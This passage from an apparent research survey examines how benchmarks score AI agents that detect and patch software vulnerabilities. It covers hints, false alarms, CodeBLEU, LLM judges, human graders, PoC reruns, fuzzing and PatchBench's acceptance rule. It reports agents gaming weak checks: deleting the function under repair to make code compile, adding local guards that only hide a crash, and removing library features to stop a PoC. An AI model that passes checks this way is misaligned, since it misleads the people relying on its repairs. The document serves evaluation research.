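The gap between 90% and 12.5% exaggerates how much harder it is to notice a flaw, because an agent gets credit for a detection only if it writes a working exploit. The exploit normally has to succeed on the current system and fail on a version in which the researchers have fixed a known vulnerability. In a third task, Exploit, agents received the full bug report but still had to write an exploit, and Codex with o3 succeeded 47.5% of the time. The drop from 47.5% to 12.5% is therefore a better estimate of how much harder the task becomes when agents must find the flaw themselves. Agents may also have received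 no credit for finding real flaws that were not in the benchmark.

Small hints helped agents detect vulnerabilities. One vulnerability, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let a user delete another organisation's project because the code did not check who owned it. An agent given the CWE learns that the problem is a missing authorisation check. If it is also given the title of the bug report, it learns that the problem concerns deleting projects. Across all eight agents and all the systems, supplying just the CWE raised the total bounty value of the detected flaws from $9,700 to $18,705.

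These models date from 2025, and newer ones have narrowed the gap. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison on memory flaws in C and C++ projects. Its patch-only agents receive a PoC and a crash report. Its end-to-end agents receive only the code and build environment, and have to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair it. Wei and colleagues use "end-to-end" for a task that includes a description of the vulnerability, so readers can't judge from the label alone how much help an agent had.

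On the first 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 82.3% of the time with the PoC and 19.2% without it. On a later set of 920, GPT-5.4 reached 87.1% and 65.9%. Part of the remaining gap comes from limited budgets, because searching a large program takes far more work than repairing a flaw when the crash report is already available. Removing a $10 limit on spending per task raised Claude Opus 4.6's end-to-end rate from 37.9% to 62.6%, but its patch-only rate only from 84.1% to 85.8%.

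The end-to-end task is also easier in one respect, because an agent can succeed by repairing any flaw it can trigger. GPT-5.4 removed the crash the testers had in mind in only 22.2% of cases. There is also some doubt about what the agents knew, because Shi and colleagues state that they withheld all information about the flaw, yet they describe successful runs as beginning with a "vulnerability description" from which the agent took function names and file paths.

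Combining finding and fixing in one score hides these differences. The overall ranking in Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) combines 60 tasks in which agents must trigger a flaw without a description and 56 in which they repair one using the PoC and crash report. Separate results are available, but the overall score doesn't show whether a model is better at finding flaws or repairing them.

Current models can repair many vulnerabilities without being given a diagnosis. In early 2026, *ZeroDayBench* reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve its 22 find-and-patch tasks on their own. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 was solving 67.1% of the 250 tasks in *CWE-bench* on a single attempt, and 79.2% at least once in four attempts. The benchmarks differ, so the two results do not give a rate of progress. *CWE-bench* is demanding because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do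 not tell the agent the type of weakness, its location or the number of vulnerable places, and they require a patch to block every exploit in the test while keeping the program working.

The agent receives a description of the likely threats and an instruction to audit the code, so even this does not test whether it would look for vulnerabilities without being told to.

### Reviewing a change before it is merged

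Developers often encounter vulnerabilities when reviewing a colleague's proposed code change. This task falls between "location" and "nothing" because the change shows where to look but not whether anything is wrong. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 real cases from nine large projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all were the original changes that introduced a vulnerability, and the rest were attempted fixes that left one in place. Each agent saw the change, its commit message and the repository.

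Eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6 found the most, but its result was not statistically distinguishable from those of GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. A report counted only if it explained the cause of the flaw. A language model judged each report against a reference explanation, and a second judge agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports.

That requirement made a large difference to the result. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. For example, a nine-line change to curl left part of the program using memory it had already released. All eight agents reported a problem in that file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake and would lead to the wrong repair. A test that checked only the location would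 have counted all eight reports as correct.

Agents were also less likely to find a flaw when its cause was spread across more files. They found about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in a single file, but fewer than four in ten when it involved five or more. Developers would probably most want a second reviewer for flaws that span many files.

### Safe code that looks dangerous

A reviewer can find more flaws just by reporting more problems. Yang and colleagues also gave the agents a repaired version of every change, and in about three-quarters of those reviews the agent still reported a problem in a file connected with the original flaw. The judge never ruled that the repaired flaw was still present. But the researchers did not know whether the code contained other flaws, so they could not say how many of these reports were false alarms.

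Every task in a repair benchmark contains a vulnerability, so an agent that always assumes the code is unsafe is never wrong. Testing whether a model can tell dangerous code from safe code requires examples that look suspicious but are known to be harmless.

AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a collection of this kind, the Deception Benchmark. It has 9,695 scored samples, about half of them vulnerable, and the model must classify each one in a single answer. One example is a web program that takes a visitor's input and queries a database. It resembles the flawed login lookup, but its query is already parameterised. In other samples the protection lies outside the code, such as in a network rule that blocks the dangerous request.

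With a direct prompt, the 12 models missed at most 5.2% of the vulnerable samples but flagged between 41.5% and 99% of the safe ones. Mistral Large caught every vulnerability and flagged 99% of the safe code. Its accuracy was 52.2%, about what it would have achieved by answering "vulnerable" every time, though it would have had a perfect score on a test made up entirely of vulnerable programs.

A stricter prompt, which AWS calls proof-of-exploit prompting, reduced false alarms but led models to miss more flaws. GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate fell from 81% to 10.1%, while the share of vulnerabilities it missed rose from 1.5% to 33.6%. No model kept both rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum for practical use.

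These rates probably overstate the errors that the same models would make on ordinary code, because AWS discarded candidate samples that leading models classified easily. AWS also did not test agents, which could look up a function's callers or run the program before deciding. It doubts that more steps would help much, since an exploit can prove that code is vulnerable but not that it is safe. That concern is reasonable, but an agent could also read the relevant configuration, which a single look at the code may not reveal.

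False alarms matter even more outside a balanced test, because most code is not vulnerable. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be wrong even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and a model misses 10% of the vulnerable functions and flags 10% of the safe ones. It would find nine vulnerable functions and flag 99 safe ones, so only one warning in 12 would be correct.

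## Scoring a fix by reading it

After a model returns a patch, testers have to decide whether it fixed the flaw. The most direct check is to run the repaired program, but many collections of vulnerable code do not allow this. Testers can instead judge the patch as text by searching it for known patterns, comparing it with the reference patch, or having a second language model or human graders assess it.

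### Two patterns for each flaw

Rashidi's *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* includes a study that scores repairs entirely by text patterns. Rashidi assembled 21 short programs in Python, JavaScript, Go and Java, each with one well-known flaw, and wrote two search patterns for each. One matches the insecure code that a repair must remove, and the other matches the secure code that it must add. For the login lookup, the first might match a query that joins strings and the second a query with placeholders. A repair counts as successful only if the first pattern no longer matches and the second now does.

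The models received each program with a plain instruction to fix the vulnerability and return the corrected code. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted 131 repairs and succeeded in 101 (77%). In about 21 of the 30 failures, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one, which Rashidi calls a partial fix.

Password storage shows why the second pattern matters. A website should keep only a scrambled version, or hash, of each password. Some of the flawed programs use MD5, an old hash function so fast that someone who steals the database can try a huge number of guesses. The usual repair replaces it with a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt. If a model only deletes the MD5 call, the program may store passwords as users typed them, which is worse than the original flaw. A rule that looks only for MD5 would pass this patch. Across the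 study, checking only for the insecure patterns would have raised the success rate from 77% to about 93%.

The second pattern also causes errors, because it rejects correct repairs that take an unexpected form. A programmer could fix the login lookup with a library that builds safe queries, and the new code would contain no placeholders. Some of the 21 partial fixes may therefore be correct. The patterns can also accept broken code. Rashidi points out that a program can call bcrypt and still handle the result badly. Similarly, a repair to the login lookup could add the placeholders and satisfy both patterns, but supply the name and password hash in the wrong order, so that nobody could log in.

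Success varied widely by weakness:

| Weakness | Successful repairs | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predictable random numbers | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Data access open to any website | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| SQL injection | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Password or key written into the code | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Server fetches any address a user supplies | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Command injection | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Login token accepted without checking its signature | 5 of 7 | 71% |
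| Cross-site scripting | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Weak password hash | 13 of 21 | 62% |
| Program objects rebuilt from untrusted data | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Path traversal | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Redirect to any address a user supplies | 0 of 3 | 0% |

Rashidi's explanation is that models do well when they can swap one library call for another and badly when they have to add a check that the original program lacked. SQL injection and path traversal fit this explanation, but weak password hashes do not. Rashidi lists them among the flaws that models repair most reliably, yet models fixed only 7 of 14 outside Python, compared with 6 of 7 in Python. The gap could be partly due to the scoring pattern, if it recognised fewer of the acceptable hash functions in some languages.

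The models' success rates ranged from 52% to 90%, but their ranking is also uncertain. The hosting service limited requests, so only two models attempted all 21 programs, and they scored 71% and 52%. Of the other five, only one attempted the redirect flaw that no model repaired.

Programmers also use static analysers, tools that search code for known weaknesses without running it. These usually look only for insecure patterns, and a lack of warnings can be weak evidence that the code is secure. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) ran the analyser Semgrep on 9,131 patches and received no warnings, although only 372 of the patches compiled. Semgrep reports nothing when it cannot parse the code, and its default rules covered few of the weaknesses in the test. Nepal and colleagues sensibly discarded the result.

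### Similarity to the reference patch

Another method scores how closely the model's patch matches the reference patch. The strictest version accepts only an exact match. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework*, a 2025 paper on training repair models, gives the example of a model that scores zero for writing `b < a` where the developers wrote `a > b`, even though the two have the same logic.

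The paper prefers CodeBLEU, which gives partial credit. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four measures:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_w + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The first term, BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words and symbols the two versions share. The second does the same but gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. The third compares the code's grammatical structure, and the fourth compares how values pass from one variable to another. *PatchBench* uses a modified version of this metric to look for remembered fixes.

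Partial credit creates the opposite problem, because most security fixes change only a small part of a function. Nepal and colleagues gave three small open models 203 vulnerable C and C++ functions and used CodeBLEU to compare the results with the developers' fixes. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.675, while an unchanged copy of the vulnerable function scored 0.775. These models are far behind current ones, but the copy's score doesn't depend on any model, so even among stronger models, one could outscore another simply by changing less.

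One remedy is to compare only the edits. If $A_h$ and $R_h$ are the lines that the developers added and removed, and $A_m$ and $R_m$ are the model's, Nepal and colleagues calculate

$$\text{diff\_F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F_1(A_h, A_m) + F_1(R_h, R_m)\right]$$

where $F_1$ measures the overlap in words and symbols, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. (If the developers only added lines, or only removed them, the score uses that half alone.) An unchanged copy now gets zero. But replacing the whole body of each function with a line that returns 0 earned an average of 0.222, slightly more than the largest model's 0.211. Deleting everything also deletes the lines that the developers removed, which probably explains the credit. Nepal and colleagues recommend the score only for screening out patches that change nothing, along with some crude deletions.

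The researchers also examined a common substitute for testing, checking whether the patch compiles. About 64% of the compile failures had causes other than the model, such as missing parts of the project or damage to the stored code. Setting the compiler to an older version of C multiplied the compile rate of the same patches by 1.8 to 2.7. When they fed compiler errors back to one model, its compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but it had made some of the code compile by deleting or replacing the function it was supposed to repair.

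Researchers still use similarity scores mainly because the alternatives take more work. *Two Views, One Fix* (2026) argues that no C/C++ repair benchmark has executable tests at the scale of the usual collections, and treats the scores as approximations rather than evidence that a vulnerability is gone. The claim about scale is debatable, because ARVO has PoCs for far more vulnerabilities than the 3,700 or so in Big-Vul, the collection that Nepal and colleagues used, although ARVO covers a narrower range of flaws. Scores also depend on the similarity measure. In *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), DeepSeek R1 had the highest score on both measures, with 33% on BLEU-4 and 89% on CodeBERTScore.

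### A second model as judge

A language model used as a judge can accept a correct repair that looks nothing like the reference. It typically receives the patched code and the name or description of the flaw, and returns a verdict. In aiXamine, a test suite from the Qatari research institute QCRI, a judge model checks each rewritten function for the named weakness, and the score is the share of rewrites it labels safe. Because the judge checks only for that weakness, a rewrite that also removes a useful feature can still pass.

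Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, compared judges of this kind with human experts. Their benchmark, CoV-Eval, gives models vulnerable C and Python programs, names the weakness and asks for a repair. To score the results they trained VC-Judge, a version of the small model Llama 3 8B, on programs labelled vulnerable or safe. They then compared several evaluators with experts on a sample of repairs:

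| Evaluator | Agreement with experts | Repair rate compared with the experts' |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 55.8% | 36.3 points higher |
| Llama 3 8B, without the extra training | 57.9% | 32.1 points higher |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 2.1 points higher |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.7% | 8.3 points lower |
| VC-Judge | 77.9% | 3.8 points lower |

VC-Judge's overall repair rate is close to the experts' partly because its errors cancel out. Together, the two columns imply that it wrongly passed about 9% of all repairs and wrongly failed about 13%, compared with roughly 40% and 4% for CodeQL. VC-Judge is therefore better suited to estimating a model's overall repair rate than to deciding whether a particular patch works.

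VC-Judge may also be less accurate on unfamiliar code, because its training included programs from CoV-Eval's detection test. Mou and colleagues tried it on another benchmark, where it caught at least 89% of the vulnerabilities in each of five languages, but they did not report how often it flagged safe code there. CoV-Eval tests whether models write working code only on a separate set of tasks, so a repair that breaks the program can count as a success. The study's 20 models, all now old, repaired between 23.7% and 66.3% of the programs by VC-Judge's count.

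A high agreement rate can also be misleading when most patches fail. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge patches that they had also tested by running the code. The judges agreed with the tests 76% to 81% of the time, but between 77% and 81% of the patches had failed, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed about as often. On a larger set of 1,000 vulnerabilities, GPT-4.1 accepted 160 of its own patches, while Gemini accepted 254 from the same set.

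In one case, a model judge approved a patch for the monitoring tool Grafana because the patch built a database address more safely. The patch did not compile, because it called a library the file had not imported. A judge that only reads the code can easily miss such an error. Wei and colleagues still consider model judges a practical substitute when approximate results are enough, but their own figures give little support for this view.

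### Human graders

Mou and colleagues treated their experts' verdicts as correct, but people also disagree about patches. Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) measured this disagreement in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, using 52 patches for five bugs that sanitizers had found. Every patch had made the failing test pass. Three of the researchers each wrote their own list of requirements for a valid fix and used it to accept or reject the patches.

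They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two graders each accept half of the patches, they will agree half the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. The three researchers reached only 0.31. They disagreed about what had caused the bugs and whether unnecessary changes should disqualify a patch. Three new graders working from shared requirements reached 0.66.

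Shi and colleagues then applied shared requirements to 115 patches for 48 bugs. The human graders eventually accepted 44 and rejected 71. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same requirements, accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches but also 22 of the 71 invalid ones, so its rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. The human graders had also disagreed about 14 of the 22 invalid patches it accepted.

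The requirements needed human editing. Gemini drafted them from the bug report and the reference patch, and people revised 44 of the 50 drafts. With the unedited drafts, Gemini accepted only 66% of the valid patches, because some requirements described the developers' solution rather than what any good fix had to do.

In *VADER*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people grade whole answers. Each of six models received the code for 174 real vulnerabilities, without being told what was wrong, and had to identify the CWE, explain the flaw, write a patch and propose a test plan. At least two security experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. The patch was worth 50% of the marks, the explanation 20%, and the classification and test plan together 30%. A patch that worked but was messy earned only partial credit, so the score reflects code style as well as security.

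The results are now mainly of historical interest. On the leaderboard from AfterQuery, the company behind the *VADER* benchmark, OpenAI's o3 is first with 54.6% and GPT-4.5 is last with 49.2%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 Beta and GPT-4.1 in between. Individual scores varied too much for these small differences to support a firm ranking. For every model, at least a quarter of the patches received no marks and at least a quarter received full marks.

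Liu and colleagues report a correlation above 0.97 between the quality of the patch and the marks for classification and test plan. They suggest that models which understand vulnerabilities better will also repair them better. In this test, good patches did usually come with good diagnoses. But whether a model found the intended flaw probably affected its marks on every part of its answer, which alone could produce a very high correlation. The same experts also marked all the parts, so their opinion of a patch may have influenced their other marks.

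CoV-Eval's repair prompt names the weakness, so a model can be fairly good at repair and still be very poor at diagnosis. Qwen1.5-14B repaired 60% of the programs, by VC-Judge's count, but correctly identified the type of weakness only 12% of the time on its own.

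## Scoring a fix by running the program

Running the repaired program answers questions that reading the patch leaves open, such as whether it builds and whether the original attack still works. Each run tests only one input, though, so the result depends heavily on which inputs the testers choose. Benchmarks use some or all of six checks. For the login lookup, these would catch different mistakes:

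| Check | Bad patch that it catches | Bad patch that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds and starts | One with a misspelt variable | One that leaves the flaw in place |
| The PoC no longer works | One that leaves the flaw in place | One that blocks only the input in the bug report |
| Regression tests pass | One that stops everyone from logging in | One that locks out O'Reilly, if no old test uses such a name |
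| Developer's tests pass | One that locks out O'Reilly, if the developers added a test for that | One that fails in a case the developers did not consider |
| Related attacks also fail | One that blocks only the input in the bug report | One that blocks attacks but opens the wrong account for some users |
| Harmless inputs give the same output as with the reference patch | One that opens the wrong account for some users | One whose mistake no test input reaches |

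### Building the program and rerunning the exploit

A patch can compile without fixing the vulnerability. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini Flash model write 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a Java collection with tests that reveal each flaw. (The paper gives the model's version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in others.) The prompt included the CWE and an instruction to preserve all functionality. Of the 277 patches that compiled, only 80 passed the vulnerability tests. For input validation flaws, 95% of the patches compiled but none removed the flaw.

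The projects' ordinary tests also let insecure patches through, because a feature can work correctly for ordinary users and still be open to attack. Of the 112 patches that passed these tests, 33 left the vulnerability in place.

Al-Maamari classifies another 164 patches, just over half of the total, as both insecure and damaging to the program's functions. The median patch passed 99.9% as many tests as the developers' fix, so many of the 164 probably failed only a test or two. If the full test suite included the vulnerability tests, a patch would have counted as damaging just for leaving the flaw in place.

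Al-Maamari also combines the results in a Security Repair Score:

$$\text{SRS} = C \times (0.5\,S + 0.5\,F)$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the patch compiles and 0 if it does not. $S$ is 0 if the vulnerability tests fail and 1 if they pass, minus a deduction for warnings from the static analyser Semgrep. $F$ is the number of ordinary tests that the patched program passes, divided by the number that the developers' version passes.

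An unchanged program compiles and passes nearly all its old tests, so it would score about 0.5. The 319 patches averaged 0.542, and only one scored between 0.8 and 1. Al-Maamari concludes that models either fully succeed at security repair or fail badly. But $S$ was 0 or 1 for practically every patch, so the formula would have produced this gap in scores regardless of how much the models understood.

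*VulnRepairEval* judges a repair solely by whether it stops the exploit. It has 23 Python CVEs from 2017 to 2024, and each model receives the vulnerable files and must find the flaw and write the patch. The researchers then run the exploit against the original and patched programs in separate containers. In 2025 the best of 12 models repaired 5 of the 23, and the average was about 7%. Most failures came from locating the flaw incorrectly. Those scores are now outdated, since the best current agents stop more than 97% of the proof-of-concept exploits in *PatchBench*, although the tasks and languages differ.

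The rule in *VulnRepairEval* is stricter than running unit tests alone, but it would accept a patch that removed the vulnerable feature or blocked only one form of the attack. Human developers also write incomplete fixes. The paper mentions one for PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, that led to a second CVE for code execution. Rerunning the original exploit would probably not have revealed the gap.

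### Tests written before and after the fix

Le and colleagues test each patch in four stages. They build the program, run the proof of concept (PoC) ten times because some flaws cause a crash only occasionally, run the regression tests, and then run the developer's tests. A bug in PHP, a programming language for websites, shows why the developer's tests matter.

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or text. If one is a number and the other is text, the function should convert the text to a number.

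PHP internally gives each type of value a numeric code, and the code for text is 6. To decide whether both endpoints were text, the function added their codes and compared the sum with 12. But a decimal number has the code 5, so pairing one with a value whose code was 7 also gave 12. The function then treated both values as text, and the program crashed when it tried to read the number as text.

The developers replaced the sum with a separate check on each endpoint, so that mixed pairs go to the part of the function that handles numbers. The patch from an automated repair system instead checks the endpoints just before the function reads them as text, and raises an error if either one isn't text.

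Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The developers' new test calls the function with a decimal number and a digit stored as text, and checks that it returns a descending list of ten decimals. The function returns that list with the developers' patch but an error with the automated one. PHP's manual allows such calls, so the automated patch could break websites that use the function correctly.

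Le and colleagues used this four-stage process to compare three generations of Claude on their 112 bugs, with the same harness and prompt:

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed regression tests | Passed developer's tests | Stopped the PoC but failed developer's tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 109 | 49 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 106 | 54 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 106 | 68 | 33 |

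Nearly every patch passes the regression tests, so they barely distinguish the models. With Opus 4.7, 101 of the 112 patches stopped the PoC, but 33 of those failed the developer's tests, so about a third of the apparent successes were doubtful.

In Le and colleagues' figures, the developer's-test rate rose faster than the PoC rate, although they write the reverse. Between the oldest and newest models, PoC successes rose by 14 and developer's-test successes by 19. Between the two newest, the gains were 6 and 14. The researchers ran each model only once, so small differences may be noise. Even so, a benchmark that reran only the PoC would have made the newest model look better than it was, while understating its improvement over earlier models.

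*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) found a similar gap in a larger experiment. Yu, Shi and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects whose maintainers had added tests with their fixes. They ran three repair systems five times on each vulnerability, using both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the tests the maintainers had added. The two studies share some researchers and use the same PHP example, so they are not fully independent.

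The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic checks failed the developer's tests, while for another 31%, none failed. The right correction to a PoC-only score therefore depends on which vulnerabilities the benchmark contains, so testers cannot just take 40% off.

Yu and colleagues examined all 1,250 failures and attributed 680 to changes that broke the program's intended behaviour, as in the PHP case, 515 to a misjudged cause, and 55 to poor coding. One of the 55 came from LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, where the model added a check for numbers that had grown too large. The check depended on arithmetic that the C++ standard leaves undefined, so a compiler could legally delete it.

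### Guarding the crash and leaving the cause

The automated PHP patch at least changed the right function. When the cause of a memory flaw is far from the crash, an agent that starts from the crash report may never find it. *PatchBench* gives the example of a 2022 vulnerability in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby.

Mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates it into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments (the values a call gives to a function) individually, but it has to pack 15 or more into an array, which the virtual machine then unpacks.

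For one kind of assignment, the compiler's limit was one too high, so the compiler could leave 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory outside the permitted area. The sanitizer reported the crash in the virtual machine, but the developers fixed the limit in the compiler.

An agent working on this flaw added a check in the virtual machine that the value was an array, and did not change the compiler. The check stopped the reported crash. But the agent did not add it to other parts of the virtual machine that read arguments, so a similar assignment could still cause an out-of-bounds read.

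The patched program could also give wrong answers without crashing. If the first argument was itself an array, it passed the new check, and the virtual machine unpacked it as if it were the whole argument list, so the function ran on the wrong values. A PoC cannot reveal this error because it tests only whether the program crashes.

The mruby task comes from SEC-bench, where a patch succeeds if it stops the PoC. By that measure, the Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 97.3% of 300 tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function in the crash stack. In the 92 tasks where the developers had made their fix outside the crash stack, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function in the stack and stopped the PoC. Some of these patches may be sound, since a flaw can have more than one good repair, but rerunning the PoC cannot distinguish the sound ones from patches like the one for mruby.

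### Testing many inputs

In April 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities from ARVO. In addition to the usual build and PoC checks, AutoPatchBench fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes with the setup that found the original crash. It then compares the model's version with the developers' version by running both on many of the resulting inputs, a method called differential testing.

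The model and the developers may have changed different functions, so AutoPatchBench looks for the nearest function above both changes in the call chain. There it uses a debugger to compare arguments, return values and local variables between the two patched programs. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary from run to run.

Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler vulnerabilities. Each model produced patches that built and stopped the PoC for about 60% of them, but only 5% to 11% also passed fuzzing and differential testing. For Llama 4 Maverick, 73 patches passed the build and the PoC. Security experts reviewed 44 of these that had also passed fuzzing and judged five correct. All five passed differential testing, as did seven of the 39 that the experts rejected.

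The success rates are out of date, and they come from a very simple repair program that could change only functions named in the crash report. The program also sent failed attempts back to the model, and Meta noticed that when models retried within the same conversation, they more often wrote patches that only hid the crash. Feedback can therefore raise a PoC score partly by giving a model more chances to find a superficial fix.

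*PatchBench* extends this approach. For every task, it compares three versions of the program: the vulnerable version $V$, the reference version $R$ with the approved fix, and the version $A$ with the agent's patch. Its rule for accepting a patch is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accept}(A) \iff\; & \forall x \in C:\ \neg\,\text{err}_A(x) \\
\land\; & \forall x \in B:\ \neg\,\text{err}_A(x) \\
\land\; & \forall x \in B':\ \text{out}_A(x) = \text{out}_R(x) \\
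\land\; & \forall t \in T:\ \text{pass}_A(t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every", $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". A patch has to satisfy all four lines:

- $C$ is the set of crashing inputs, which cause the target sanitizer error in $V$ but not in $R$. It includes the original PoC. None of them may cause a sanitizer error, written $\text{err}_A(x)$, in the agent's version.
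- $B$ is the set of harmless inputs, which cause no sanitizer error in either $V$ or $R$. They must not cause one in $A$ either, so the patch cannot introduce a new memory error on these inputs.
- $B'$ contains the harmless inputs whose output the researchers can compare. They run $R$ three times and drop any input whose output changes. For the rest, the output of the agent's version must match the reference. Depending on the program, the output may be a decoded value, a file or a printed result.
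- $T$ is the set of project tests that $R$ passes. The agent's version has to pass every one of them.

The image viewer described earlier accepts a wrong height in `read_header` and crashes later in `copy_row`. An agent could add a check in `copy_row` that stops the PoC, but the patch fails the first line if another image with a wrong height crashes the viewer in a different function. The agent could instead reject every image above a certain height. That would block every malformed image, but it would also reject a valid tall photograph that the reference version opens, so the patch would fail the third line.

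Two fuzzers each run for ten minutes to generate the inputs. One starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program for a while and then branches off. It found a median of 33 additional crashing inputs per vulnerability, while a conventional fuzzer found four. It also produces harmless inputs that pass close to the flaw, where a carelessly written patch is most likely to cause problems.

The researchers compare the patched program's outputs with those of the reference version because the vulnerable program's outputs may be wrong. In mruby, for example, a correct repair changes how the program handles some calls. Comparing against a reference works for a benchmark but not for a newly discovered flaw, which has no reference patch. *PatchBench* suggests that developers could compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but that comparison would flag behaviour that a correct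 patch is supposed to change.

### How many patches pass PatchBench's checks

*PatchBench* tested 11 combinations of agent and model on its 213 tasks. Each agent could rerun the PoC while it worked, and the prompt asked it to fix the underlying cause. Six of the results show the pattern:

| Agent and model | Original PoC stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Behaviour checks passed | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
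| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

"Behaviour checks" covers the last three lines of the formula. Atlantis and RoboDuck finished first and third in the AI Cyber Challenge.

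Codex had the best overall result, stopping 97.2% of the PoCs but solving only 59.2% of the tasks. Across all 11 combinations, the averages were 83.1% and 45.3%, so scoring by the PoC alone made the solve rate look 1.83 times as high as it was. It also changed the ranking, since OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Passing the behaviour checks alone is weak evidence of a repair, because an unrepaired program still works normally on harmless inputs. That is probably why RoboDuck passed them on more tasks than it stopped the PoC. The solve rate avoids this problem by requiring a patch to pass every check, including stopping the PoC.

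The factor of 1.83 probably overstates the inflation in other benchmarks, because *PatchBench* selects flaws whose fix lies outside the crash stack. Those flaws are the ones whose cause a check at the crash site is most likely to miss. Le and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did not select flaws this way, and they usually found smaller gaps, with around a third to a half of apparent successes failing the developer's tests.

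Spending more money on each task made little difference. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%. Under the standard limit, 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

The researchers examined the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check. In 41 of them, Codex had added a local safeguard that other crashing inputs could bypass. Other agents sometimes removed useful features. For example, the agent Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts details from encrypted connections. The PoC no longer caused a crash, but the library lost a large part of its function.

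Comparing outputs caught errors that every other check missed, and without it solve rates would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Even so, some bad patches passed every check. The researchers reviewed the Codex patches that had passed and found that 7.1% still left part of the vulnerability's cause in place. Rejecting those patches would reduce Codex's score to about 55%.

### Wrong patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

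The AI Cyber Challenge gave teams a strong reason to check their patches. According to Zhang and colleagues' study of the competition, a patch earned up to six points, compared with two for a PoC, and a low accuracy rate reduced a team's score. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's PoCs, so a patch that blocked only its own team's PoC could fail.

All seven finalists rebuilt the program and reran at least one PoC before submitting, and six also ran the project's tests. Three used a language model as a judge, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program. None compared the program's output with a reference, because the teams did not have one.

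People still found many mistakes in patches that had passed automatic checks. *PatchBench* cites the competition study as finding that 16% to 38% of such patches from Atlantis and Claude Code were wrong. The 38% was for Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer models. The team, which had built Atlantis, ran ten combinations of agent and model on the 63 flaws from the final. Each had up to three attempts to produce a patch that built, passed the project's tests and stopped the PoC. The researchers read all 630 results, and a second person checked 456 of them.

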